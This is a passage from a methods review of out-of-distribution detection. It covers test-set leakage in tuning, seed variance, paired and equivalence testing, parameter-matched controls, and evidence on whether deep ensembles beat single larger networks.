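Researchers tuned the settings of many earlier OOD detectors on the test images. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside validation images. For CIFAR-10, these were 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from 20 other classes that do not appear in the OOD test sets. They also used the validation images to choose which checkpoint, or saved state of the network, to use in the final test.

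Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured what happens without this separation in detectors of unusual graphs, such as molecules. Eight of the 14 code bases they audited used test labels to choose checkpoints or settings. For 12 detectors on nine datasets, picking the checkpoint with the best test AUROC instead of the last one added 5.12 points (95% interval 3.97 to 6.24).

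Part of that gain is real, because some checkpoints are better than the last one. To estimate how much, Lu and Yan chose the checkpoint on half of the test graphs and scored it on the other half, where it beat the last checkpoint by 2.86 points. Choosing and scoring on the same half added another 3.64 points, which would not carry over to new data.

This inflation does not always cancel out when both arms benefit from it. Hossain and colleagues ran three detectors with the same data splits and ten seeds. When they chose the checkpoint using test data, a detector called DEMO led on one dataset with an AUROC of 88.8, ahead of NSReg at 87.6. When they used validation data instead, DEMO fell to 77.4, below NSReg at 79.3.

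A researcher without OOD validation data can use noise or altered ID images instead. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out that generating these also requires choosing a setting, such as the strength of the alteration. The researcher should fix that setting once for all arms. A stricter test also holds out whole OOD datasets.

### How much the seed matters

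In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained the same DenseNet-121 on ImageNet with five random seeds, which determine the initial weights and the order of the training data. The five networks had nearly the same accuracy, from 74.25% to 74.46%, but differed greatly in how well they detected the iNaturalist photographs. RankFeat, one of the scores they tested, is computed after removing the dominant pattern from the features.

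| Detection score | FPR95 over five seeds | AUROC over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 55.68–60.97 | 86.19–87.28 |
| Energy | 52.86–60.92 | 87.56–89.77 |
| RankFeat | 46.58–84.70 | 78.61–87.27 |

Energy had a much lower FPR95 than RankFeat with the fourth seed (53.31 vs. 84.70) but a higher one with the fifth (60.92 vs. 46.58). A paper that used only one seed could have reported either ranking.

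Other detectors vary less between seeds. *GradPCA* (2025) reports a range of roughly 3 AUROC points over ten seeds of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, which is still large compared with the one or two points that a structure may add. Zhang and colleagues used three training runs per method on their smaller benchmarks but only one on the full ImageNet, so small gaps in their ImageNet results call for particular caution.

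A common shortcut is to train each arm once and compute a confidence interval by resampling the test images. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated this for AUROC. When training runs had a standard deviation of one point, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between the methods only about 53% of the time. Resampling the images doesn't account for how much the measured difference could change if either network were retrained.

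Researchers should decide how to handle occasional bad runs before the experiment starts. In a public collection of 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differ only in seed, Knopov and Shvai found that the worst tenth were at least 2 percentage points less accurate than the median, and the worst network was 8 points below it. A set of five runs has a 0.9⁵ = 59% chance of including none from that worst tenth. Dropping a failed run from one arm but not the other can create a difference between them, so researchers should report how often runs fail in each arm.

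### Pairing seeds and averaging OOD datasets

A paired comparison subtracts the baseline's score from the structured model's score within each seed. If s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the two arms and ρ is the correlation between their scores, the difference has variance

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B

If each arm's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the variance of the difference between arms is 2 when the correlation ρ between their scores is 0, and 0.4 when ρ = 0.8. Pairing therefore helps when the arms share something that affects both scores, such as a data split or a frozen classifier.

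Sharing only the seed number may not help, since networks of different shapes get different initial weights from the same seed. In two comparisons of small CIFAR-10 networks, Knopov and Shvai found same-seed correlations of −0.23 and −0.44, neither distinguishable from zero with ten pairs. The analysis should still treat the runs as paired, but the researcher should not count on pairing to reduce the number of runs needed.

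Each seed gives one independent result, however many OOD datasets are used. Five seeds tested on four datasets give 20 AUROCs, but the four from one seed come from the same network. The simplest solution is to average the AUROCs over the datasets within each run, which leaves one difference per seed. Averaging can also reduce noise. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), the standard deviation of one language-model probe's score across seeds was 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three.

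The average can hide effects in opposite directions, so a paper should also report the result on each dataset. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of two training methods, the average AUROC differed by 0.56 points, but one method was 2.8 points ahead on a dataset of house numbers and 1.2 points behind on a dataset of scenes.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead rank the detectors within each combination of dataset and training method, then identify the group they cannot statistically separate from the best. Ranks prevent a dataset with unusually large differences from dominating the comparison, but they also discard the size of the gain, which a reader needs to judge whether a structure is worth adding.

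### An invented example with five seeds

Suppose, in an invented experiment, that the structured model beats the parameter-matched baseline by these amounts, averaged over the OOD datasets.

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in AUROC points | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The standard deviation of the five differences is 0.68, so the standard error of the mean is 0.68/√5 = 0.305. For five values, the 95% interval extends 2.776 standard errors on each side:

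0.6 ± 2.776 × 0.305 = −0.25 to 1.45

The interval includes zero, so the experiment does not establish a benefit. The structured model won with four of the five seeds, but if the two models were equally good, it would still win at least four about 19% of the time. Even five wins would not be significant at the 0.05 level under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired results. Hossain and colleagues note that the test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, so they used ten seeds, which lowers the minimum to 0.002.

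The interval doesn't establish equality either, since it includes a gain of 1.4 points, which is more than the 1 point the structure added in the earlier example (84 against 83). Claiming equality requires evidence that any difference is small.

### Equivalence margins

An equivalence margin is the largest difference that the researcher would treat as unimportant. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests, checks whether the data rule out both a benefit and a loss larger than the margin. Running each test at the 5% level is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

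In the invented experiment, the 90% interval is 0.6 ± 2.132 × 0.305, or −0.05 to 1.25. The result is inconclusive with a margin of 1 point, because the interval extends above 1, but the two models would count as equivalent with a margin of 1.5 points. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the interval can therefore choose which of these conclusions to report.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much the choice of equivalence margin matters with real models. It compares ten pairs of language-model designs by their loss. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten were at 0.03.

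The margin should depend on the decision that the experiment informs. If the structure makes a detector harder to maintain, the margin could be the smallest gain that would justify the extra maintenance. It could also be a share of a known gain. *Learned but Not Read* (2026) uses 20% of a reference improvement. For a structure that raised AUROC from 80 to 84, that rule would give a margin of 0.8 points. The paper took its reference improvement from the test set and calls the margin exploratory, so a separate pilot would be a better source for the reference improvement.

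Small margins need many runs. For two arms with independent runs, Knopov and Shvai estimate the number of runs per arm as

n ≥ 2s²(z₀.₉₅ + z₀.₉₀)²/δ²

Here s is the standard deviation between runs, δ is the margin, and the z values are 1.645 and 1.282. This gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the methods are truly equal. The numbers below use s = 0.80 points, from their case study, and a correction for small samples.

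| Margin in AUROC points | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 |
| 1.0 | 12 |
| 2.0 | at least 5 |

The original experiment had only two runs per method and an equivalence margin of 1 point. Knopov and Shvai estimate that it had about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, so we can learn almost nothing about the methods from its failure to do so. If the true difference were 0.56 points instead of zero, showing equivalence within the same margin would take about 42 runs per method.

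A small pilot can be used to estimate s, but the estimate is often too low. When Knopov and Shvai planned experiments from pilots of five runs per arm, the success rate was 60% to 66% instead of the intended 80%. Planning with an upper confidence bound on the variance raised it to 78% to 80%, but required about one and a half times as many runs.

If the researcher had set the margin at 1 point in advance, a defensible report of the invented result would be: "Over five seeds, the structured model scored 0.6 AUROC points above an equally tuned, parameter-matched baseline (95% interval −0.25 to 1.45). This result establishes neither a benefit from the structure nor equivalence within 1 point."

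### Four outcomes and the claims they permit

The three-arm subtraction estimates the effects of size and structure, but the claim depends on the intervals around those estimates. In the table, "equals" and "matches" mean the 90% interval lies inside the margin. "Beats" and "falls between" mean the 95% intervals exclude zero.

| Large plain model | Claim the result permits |
|---|---|
| Equals the structured model | Ordinary parameters improve detection as much as the structure does at this size |
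| Falls between the base network and the structured model | Size explains part of the gain, and the structure adds more at this size |
| Matches the base network | Enlarging the plain network in this way does not explain the gain |
| Beats both | A plain network makes better use of the added parameters |

If an interval meets neither condition, the comparison is inconclusive. An interval can also meet both. Knopov and Shvai compared two learning rates on a language task and found an accuracy difference of 0.40 points, with a 90% interval from 0.28 to 0.52. That interval excludes zero and lies entirely within a margin of 1 point.

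The second and third outcomes support the structure as a whole, but not the paper's explanation of why it works. Testing that explanation still requires the generic head or the disabled-structure control.

### Crossing size with structure

A structure may help only small models or only large ones. The earlier two-by-two table of size and structure can reveal this if its two sizes are far apart, such as 10 and 40 million parameters. These invented AUROCs show two possible patterns.

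| | Plain, small | Structured, small | Plain, large | Structured, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only small models | 80 | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| Helps only large models | 80 | 80 | 84 | 87 |

The interaction is the structure's gain in the large model minus its gain in the small one. It is 0 − 3 = −3 in the first row and 3 − 0 = 3 in the second. Testing only one size would show either a 3-point benefit or none, depending on the size.

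For each seed, the researcher should calculate the interaction, which is the difference between the gains at the two sizes, and then put an interval around the mean across seeds. A significant gain at one size and a non-significant gain at the other do not show that the gain depends on size, since the two gains may hardly differ. The interaction combines four scores instead of two, so with independent runs of equal variance it needs twice as many runs per arm to be as precise as a single gain.

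The optimizer study by Wen and colleagues found a benefit that shrank with model size. The best new optimizers were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Results from the small models alone would have exaggerated the benefit for the large ones.

The structure's gain in AUROC can also shrink because the scale stops at 100. Going from 80 to 84 removes a fifth of the wrongly ordered pairs, and so does going from 90 to 92, though the gain in points is half as large. Reporting both the gain in points and the share of errors removed lets a reader see whether the interaction depends on the scale.

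### The size a plain network would need

A gain of one AUROC point is hard to judge on its own. It can also be expressed as an equivalent size, which is the number of parameters a plain network would need to reach the structured model's score. Wen and colleagues similarly measure an optimizer's benefit by how much training text AdamW would need to reach the same loss.

In the earlier invented example, the structured model with 12 million parameters scored the same as a plain network with 16 million, at a point where plain networks were still improving with size. Its equivalent size is therefore 16 million, so adding the structure helps as much as adding about a third more parameters.

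The equivalent size needs an interval too. Suppose the structured model's AUROC is uncertain by half a point either way, from 83.5 to 84.5. The lower score is halfway between those of the plain networks with 12 and 16 million parameters, so interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives √(12 × 16) = 13.9 million. The upper score is halfway between those of the networks with 16 and 24 million, which gives √(16 × 24) = 19.6 million. Half a point of uncertainty in AUROC therefore becomes a range of about 14 to 20 million parameters, and uncertainty in the plain networks' scores would widen it.

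If the equivalent size is smaller than the structured model's own size, the structure wastes parameters. For example, if the 12-million-parameter model scored 82, it would match a plain network of about 11.3 million parameters.

Sometimes the plain network doesn't match the structured network's score at any tested size. If the plain network levels off at 83.4 and its largest version has 24 million parameters, the researcher should report the matching size as "more than 24 million" rather than extrapolate. This plateau supports the structure more strongly than a gain at one size does, because enlarging the plain network further seems unlikely to close the gap. If the plain network's score falls and then recovers as the network grows, several sizes may match the structured score, and the researcher should report them all.

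### Signs of a weak control

A structure can look good because its control is poor. Several signs are visible in a paper's training details and results:

- The control is undertrained. Its validation score is still rising when training ends, or it fits the training data less well than the smaller base network does. Wen and colleagues saw optimizers change places late in training, as the learning rate fell, so stopping early can reverse a ranking.
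- The control is badly tuned. It inherited its learning rate from the base network, its best setting lies at the edge of the search range, or it had fewer trials than the structured model.
- The control comes from a different architecture family. Fang and colleagues compared three DenseNet-121 networks, with 23.9 million parameters in total, with one ResNet-50 of 25.6 million. The sizes are close, but a difference could come from the DenseNet design as well as from combining three networks. A widened DenseNet would remove that doubt.
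- The control has only one size, which may be an unlucky point on the size curve.

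## Ensembles against one larger network

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, usually with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. It is the most studied structure that adds parameters. A four-member ensemble has four times the parameters of the base network and needs four times the computation per image. An ensemble reliably beats one of its members, but that comparison doesn't control for size. The parameter-matched baseline for four copies of a convolutional network is a single network about twice as wide.

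### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar inputs

The usual argument that ensembles offer more than size is that their members can disagree. All members learn from the same examples, so they should agree about inputs that resemble those examples, but nothing in training makes them agree about other inputs. If they do disagree more about OOD inputs, their disagreement can help detect those inputs. A single network of any size cannot provide this signal because it makes only one prediction.

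Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested this argument by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction with class probabilities p_k as

U(p) = 1 − Σ_k p_k²

This is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For an ensemble,

U(averaged prediction) = diversity + average U of the members

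Diversity is the variance of each class probability across the ensemble members, summed over the classes. Three invented pairs of predictions for two classes show how the parts can differ.

| Predictions of the two members | Ensemble uncertainty | Diversity | Average member uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

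The first two ensembles are equally uncertain for opposite reasons. A single network could also predict (0.5, 0.5), but it has no equivalent of two confident members that disagree. The argument for ensembles therefore holds only if diversity itself rises on OOD inputs, not just the members' own uncertainty.

### Diversity at equal member uncertainty

Abe and colleagues trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they trained five copies each of AlexNet and ResNet-101 and used five existing ResNet-50s as a third ensemble. All their OOD images belonged to classes the networks had been trained on. CIFAR10.1 and ImageNetV2 are new test sets collected by repeating the original procedures. CINIC10 has the ten CIFAR-10 classes but takes its pictures from the ImageNet collection. Two other sets add blur, fog, noise and similar distortions to the original test images.

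Diversity was higher on the shifted images, as the argument predicts. Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, and the gap in diversity almost disappeared. In their two main examples, average diversity at a given member uncertainty differed by only about 1%. Diversity had risen because shifted images made the individual members less certain, and less certain members tend to differ more.

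A few combinations of architecture and artificial distortion, such as DenseNet-169 with the strongest noise, did show a sizeable difference, but they followed no consistent pattern. The test can detect the effect when it exists. Abe and colleagues applied the same idea to a Gaussian process, a statistical model with an exact formula for its uncertainty, fitted to 25 points between 0 and 5. Between −5 and 0, where the model had no data, the part of its uncertainty that corresponds to diversity was much higher, even at equal noise levels.

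The result weakens the claim that disagreement among networks gives separate evidence that an input is out-of-distribution. It doesn't show that one network's uncertainty is as useful as an ensemble's, because the quantity held fixed is an average over five networks.

### Four ResNet-18s and one WideResNet-18-4

If diversity doesn't specifically mark unfamiliar inputs, it may measure how much a prediction would improve with more capacity. Abe and colleagues examined this with the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, where lower is better. On any input, the diversity equals the members' average Brier score minus the ensemble's Brier score. In the last row of the table above, if the first class is correct, the members score 0.02 and 0.50, an average of 0.26. Their averaged prediction of (0.7, 0.3) scores 0.18, an improvement of 0.08,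 which equals the diversity.

Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one larger network, a WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1. For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1, so ensembling and enlarging the network mostly helped on the same images.

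Those correlations are inflated because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18. When that network does badly on an image, both the ensemble and the larger network have room for a large gain. Even if the three models' Brier scores were independent across images and had equal variance, the two gains would have a correlation of 0.5. Abe and colleagues also ran controls that provide better evidence. They replaced the ensemble with another single network of similar performance, or the large network with another ensemble of similar performance, and could not distinguish the resulting patterns of improvement from the original one. They did not test for equivalence, but the result suggests that the ensemble's gains are not specific to ensembling.

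The comparison matches performance, but it is unclear whether it also matches parameters. The four ResNet-18s have 44.7 million parameters in total, while the size of the single network depends on what "width 4" means.

| Meaning of "width 4" | Approximate parameters |
|---|---|
| Every layer is four times as wide as in a ResNet-18 | 179 million |
| Only the inner layer of each block is four times as wide, as in PyTorch's wide ResNets | 44 million |
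| The narrow base of the original Wide ResNets, which starts at 16 channels, is multiplied by 4 | 3 million |

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) describes the network as four times as wide, which favours the first meaning. The large network would then have four times as many parameters as the ensemble it equalled. For a fixed parameter budget, that result would favour the ensemble, unless a smaller single network would have done just as well. The natural candidate is the WideResNet-18-2, which has about 45 million parameters under the same reading. Abe and colleagues also trained that network and used it as a control in a similar comparison involving four VGG-11 networks. Anyone who wants to reuse the result as a size control should first count the weights in the released code.

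### Effective robustness

A model can do better on shifted images simply because it is better at the task. Abe and colleagues use effective robustness to separate this from a special resistance to shift. They plot the error of many single networks on familiar images against their error on shifted ones, and the points usually lie close to a line. A model is effectively robust if its error on shifted images is lower than the line predicts from its error on familiar ones.

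Suppose the line predicts 83% accuracy on shifted images for a network with 94% accuracy on familiar ones, and 85% for a network with 95%. If an ensemble's members score 94% and 83%, and the ensemble scores 95% and 85%, it has gained two points on shifted images but has no effective robustness, because a single network with 95% accuracy on familiar images would be expected to make the same gain.

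Across 93 single models and 274 ensembles trained on ImageNet, the ensembles followed the same linear trend as the single models between in-distribution error and error on ImageNetV2. A straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in ImageNetV2 error in each group. The pattern was similar for CIFAR-10, but the appendix prints identical fit statistics for CINIC10 and CIFAR10.1, probably by mistake, so the ImageNet figures are safer to cite. Ensembles and single networks also overlapped when Abe and colleagues replaced error with the Brier score or the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

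Greater variety among the members made no difference. Abe and colleagues built ensembles from four networks of similar accuracy but different architectures, and these followed the same trend. The trend also held for models that imitate an ensemble inside one network, such as MC Dropout, which makes several predictions with different units switched off.

Effective robustness compares models at matched accuracy, so it excludes any benefit an ensemble gains by becoming more accurate. Abe and colleagues accept that this benefit is real and recommend ensembling as a convenient way to get it, noting that training a single network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. Their result concerns the kind of improvement and doesn't settle whether an ensemble or one larger network improves more for the same number of parameters.

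### Disagreement about new classes

A picture from a new class has no correct answer among the known classes, so the line relating familiar to shifted accuracy doesn't apply to it. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the disagreement argument on such pictures. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets, which ranged from similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise.

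They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ_k p_k log p_k, which also grows as the probability spreads out. Diversity is then the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The table shows averages over the nine OOD sets.

| Model | Detection score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Entropy | 85.98 | 62.12 |
| One network | Energy | 88.56 | 47.71 |
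| Five networks | Diversity | 83.46 | 78.84 |
| Five networks | Average member entropy | 88.07 | 57.48 |
| Five networks | Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.21 | 57.97 |
| Five networks | Average energy | 90.16 | 43.38 |

Diversity was a worse detector than a single network's entropy. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 90.05, compared with 59.22 for the single network. This is because members can disagree strongly only when their individual predictions are confident, as in the earlier invented example of (1, 0) and (0, 1). On new classes, every member's prediction is often uncertain, which limits how much the members can disagree. The images that average entropy detects most easily can therefore have low diversity.

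The one clear exception was ImageNet-O, where diversity was the best score. That dataset contains images selected because a trained ResNet classified them confidently, so disagreement may be useful against inputs that produce false confidence, even if it is a poor general detector.

In the three sets they plotted, Xia and Bouganis also found that diversity at a given average entropy was about the same for familiar images and new classes, apart from a slight increase on textures. This extends the central finding of Abe and colleagues from shifted images to new classes.

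The five networks still detected out-of-distribution inputs better than one when both used the same kind of score. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each member makes different detection errors, and that averaging the scores partly cancels them. With energy as the score, using five networks instead of one raised the average AUROC by 1.6 points. Replacing entropy with energy in a single network raised it by 2.6 points without extra parameters, and that single network also beat five networks with entropy.

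Part of the ensemble's gain may come from better classification, since averaging reduced the error on ID images from 19.01% to 16.28%. For MSP, Krumpl and colleagues measured an AUROC 23 points higher with correctly classified ID images than with misclassified ones. If the same gap applied here, the higher accuracy would explain about 0.6 of the 2.2 points that MSP gained from ensembling. The rest could still be an effect of size, because the experiment has no larger single network. A ResNet-50 about 2.2 times as wide would have been the matched control.

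### Two comparisons at nearly equal size

Fang and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks of similar total size and tested them on new classes. Their ImageNet pair is the one mentioned earlier, three DenseNet-121s and one ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, three ResNet-18s have 33.5 million parameters in total and one WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million. The single network is 7% to 9% larger in each pair. The ensembles average their members' logits or features before computing a detection score.

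The two models in each pair also differ in architecture. For ImageNet, the paper's separate results for a single DenseNet-121 help show how much this matters. The table gives AUROC averaged over four OOD sets.

| Detection score | One DenseNet-121 (8.0 million) | Three DenseNet-121s (23.9 million) | One ResNet-50 (25.6 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.1 | 83.6 | 82.3 |
| Energy | 86.6 | 88.7 | 86.7 |
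| GradNorm | 75.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 67.6 | 75.2 | 58.0 |
| RankFeat | 85.8 | 90.6 | 71.4 |

With RankFeat, the ensemble beats the ResNet-50 by 19 points. But a single DenseNet-121, with less than a third of the ResNet-50's parameters, already beats it by 14, so most of the gap reflects how much better RankFeat suits the DenseNet architecture. With Mahalanobis, architecture accounts for nearly 10 of the 17 points. A reader who saw only the two right-hand columns could easily credit the ensemble with the whole gap in both cases.

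MSP and energy give a cleaner comparison, because one DenseNet-121 scores almost the same as the ResNet-50 despite having fewer parameters. Using three DenseNets instead of one adds between one and two points. This is modest evidence for ensembling, although the ResNet-50 does slightly better with GradNorm.

The CIFAR-10 results point the other way. These are averages over five OOD sets.

| Detection score | Three ResNet-18s | One WideResNet-28-10 |
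|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 92.4 |
| ODIN | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| Energy | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 92.9 | 94.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.4 | 86.9 |

The single network had the higher average with every score. Much of its advantage came from house numbers, where its AUROC with energy was 95.8 and the ensemble's was 88.0. The ensemble was slightly ahead on textures and scenes with MSP, ODIN and energy. In another of the paper's experiments, one ResNet-18 averaged 91.5 with energy, though that figure comes from a single seed. Compared with that average, the three-network ensemble seems to have gained about one point, and the larger network, which has a different design, about two and a half.

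Fang and colleagues conclude that extra capacity doesn't necessarily improve detection, and that the result depends on the architecture, the OOD data and the detector. Their results support this, but can't show whether an ensemble beats one larger network of the same design, since neither pair includes one.

### The theory of splitting a fixed budget

Theorists have studied the choice between one large model and several small ones in random-feature models. Such a model is like a network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training sets only the weights of the last layer. A ridge penalty discourages large weights. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, write the expected squared error of K averaged models as

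error = bias² + variance / K

The bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over all possible random features, and the variance measures how much one model's prediction depends on its particular features. Averaging reduces only the variance. Two members remove half of it, three remove two thirds and four remove three quarters, so the benefit of adding another member shrinks quickly.

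The detection results of Fang and colleagues follow the same pattern. With the energy score, an ensemble of two DenseNets had an average AUROC 1.6 points higher than a single DenseNet. From that gain, the formula predicts gains of 2.1 points for three networks and 2.4 for four, and the measured gains were 2.1 and 2.3. AUROC is not a squared error, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but it fits the idea that ensembling averages out random differences between networks.

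With a fixed budget, adding members to an ensemble makes each one smaller. Ruben and colleagues prove that when a fixed number of features is divided among K models, the lowest achievable error rises with K, so one large model is always best. Smaller models have more bias, which averaging can't remove. Adding features to a single model, with its ridge penalty adjusted to keep the bias constant, reduces variance faster than adding members does.

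The proof assumes that each option uses its best ridge penalty. With a badly chosen penalty, the large model can overfit and perform worse than the ensemble. Ruben and colleagues also found that, in two-class CIFAR-10 classification, ensembles came close to their best performance over a wider range of penalties. An ensemble may therefore outperform the large model in practice because it is easier to tune, which is a real advantage but doesn't show that it uses parameters better.

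If each ensemble member has many more features than there are training examples, the error depends almost entirely on the total number of features, so four models of 10,000 features do about as well as one of 40,000. If the members are small relative to the data, splitting can increase the error substantially. For their CIFAR-10 task, Ruben and colleagues' fitted values imply that error falls roughly as the total number of features to the power −0.10ℓ, where ℓ is 1 if all the added features go into larger members and 0 if they all go into more members. A tenfold increase in features then cuts the error by about 21% at ℓ = 1 and 11% at ℓ = 0.5. At ℓ = 0, adding features eventually stops reducing the error.

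Dern and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for large ensemble members under weaker assumptions about the features. They prove that the average of infinitely many such models, each able to fit the training data exactly, gives the same prediction as one infinitely wide model on every input, including OOD inputs. In that limit, any detection score computed from the averaged prediction would be the same for the ensemble and the single model. Disagreement among the ensemble's members would still provide an additional signal.

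They also show that the disagreement equals the expected squared difference between one member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model, which is how much the prediction would change with more capacity. This agrees with what Abe and colleagues observed in ResNets. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the disagreement is also proportional to a Gaussian process's uncertainty, which rises away from the training data. That link can fail with more realistic features. In a small example with ReLU features, which set negative values to zero, the two quantities differed substantially across the input range.

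The theorems compare an ensemble with a single model that has the same total number of features, which corresponds to equal total width in a network, as in the first reading of the WideResNet-18-4. Four random-feature models with N features each have as many trained weights as one model with 4N. But a convolutional network of four times the width has about 16 times the weights, or four times as many as the four small networks together. A parameter-matched network has only double the width of each small network, so the theorems do not guarantee that it will match four copies.

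Dern and colleagues also tested fully trained networks. Ensembles of small networks, each with three layers of 256 units, predicted house prices about as well as single networks with the same total number of parameters. This supports the theory beyond models with fixed random features, but regression on 12,000 examples is very different from detecting new classes in images.

### Calibration, shifted images and new classes

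Ensembles do not appear to be consistently better calibrated than a comparable single network. Abe and colleagues grouped predictions by confidence and measured the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Ensembles were no better calibrated on shifted images than single networks that were similarly calibrated on familiar images. The test is less convincing on ImageNet, where the trend line explained only about 10% of the variation. With expected calibration error, a more common measure that uses the absolute gap, ensembles were somewhat more robust on CIFAR10.1 but mostly overlapped with single networks in the other two comparisons.

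The case that a single network can match an ensemble is stronger for accuracy on shifted images of known classes. Across hundreds of models and several datasets, ensembles improve this accuracy by about as much as their better performance on familiar images predicts. A single network that performs as well on familiar images should therefore do as well on shifted ones, though the trend doesn't show how many parameters it would need.

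The evidence is least settled for detecting new classes. Diversity among an ensemble's members is usually a poor score for this task, but averaging a good score, such as energy, over several networks helps. Of the two comparisons at nearly equal size, one favours the ensemble and the other favours the single larger network. In both, the ensemble and the single network also have different architectures.

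A model that performs better on familiar inputs is also not necessarily better at detecting new classes. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles in which each member also represents uncertainty about its own weights. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture and built ensembles of 2 to 20 members. Among ensembles of 10 or 20, those that represented weight uncertainty had a slightly higher AUROC on OOD data but generally predicted familiar data less well. We therefore can't assume that a result like the one for effective robustness holds for new classes.

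The elaborate ensembles also need to be matched on memory. One of them, SWAG, stores up to 100 versions of the weights to describe the uncertainty around each member. Jordahn and colleagues point out that it often uses much more memory than adding ordinary members would. Matching only the number of members would leave out this difference, so a fair comparison would match storage and give the ordinary ensemble far more members.

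A direct test for detecting new classes would compare four ResNet-18s with one ResNet-18 of double width, each tuned separately. Both would use MSP and energy scores on the same OOD sets, with a single ResNet-18 as the base network. If the ensemble scored higher, the researcher could try three and four times the base width to find the size at which one network matches the ensemble. The reverse design keeps the total parameter count fixed and splits one network into smaller members, as in the Packed-Ensembles of Laurent and colleagues.

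Five independent ensembles of four require 20 trained networks, while five runs of the wide baseline require five. Abe and colleagues instead made five ensembles of four from five trained networks per architecture, so any two ensembles share three members. Fang and colleagues also drew their ImageNet ensembles repeatedly from a pool of five DenseNets. Overlapping ensembles give similar results partly because they contain the same networks, so the spread between them understates how much results would vary across newly trained ensembles.

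## Detectors fitted on top of a frozen network

Some post-hoc detectors have their own parameters, which researchers fit to the frozen classifier's features or logits using ID images and a sample of OOD images. These detectors can have anywhere from one tunable constant to hundreds of thousands of weights. Because all the added parameters are in the detector, researchers can easily control for size by fitting a small and a large detector on the same frozen outputs.

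A suitable OOD sample is harder to obtain. It can improve the boundary between ID and OOD inputs, but *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that outliers that fully represent what the detector will meet in use are hard to find. Researchers usually check a fitted detector on new images from the same OOD dataset. This shows whether the detector memorised individual images, but not whether it relies on features specific to that dataset. For example, a detector fitted with photographs of house numbers as its OOD sample might rely on digits, so it would do well on new house numbers but could still miss an unfamiliar animal.

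### Holding out images or whole datasets

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much of a fitted detector's score depends on having the tested dataset in the fitting data. They split the ID validation images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves t_a and t_b. They then fitted the same kind of detector in two ways:

- The within protocol uses A and t_a.
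- The hold-out protocol uses A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets.

Both versions take the same test, which is to separate B from t_b. If w(t) and h(t) are the AUROCs under the within and hold-out protocols, the inflation is their average difference over the benchmark's OOD datasets:

I = mean_t [w(t) − h(t)]

The ImageNet benchmark has five OOD datasets. To test on textures, the within protocol fits the detector on half of the texture images, and the hold-out protocol fits it on half of each of the other four datasets. If the AUROC were 95 under the within protocol and 88 under the hold-out protocol, the within protocol would inflate the textures result by 7 points. A shortage of OOD images would rarely explain such a gap, because the hold-out protocol fits the detector on more of them than the within protocol does for every ImageNet test except SSB-hard, a large set of classes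 close to ImageNet's own.

The study covers 11 public ImageNet classifiers and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, with three seeds each. Leaving out whole datasets is an established idea, and some benchmarks already require a form of it. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) allows fitting only on far-OOD datasets when the test uses near-OOD ones, and vice versa.

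### A reference score with nothing to fit

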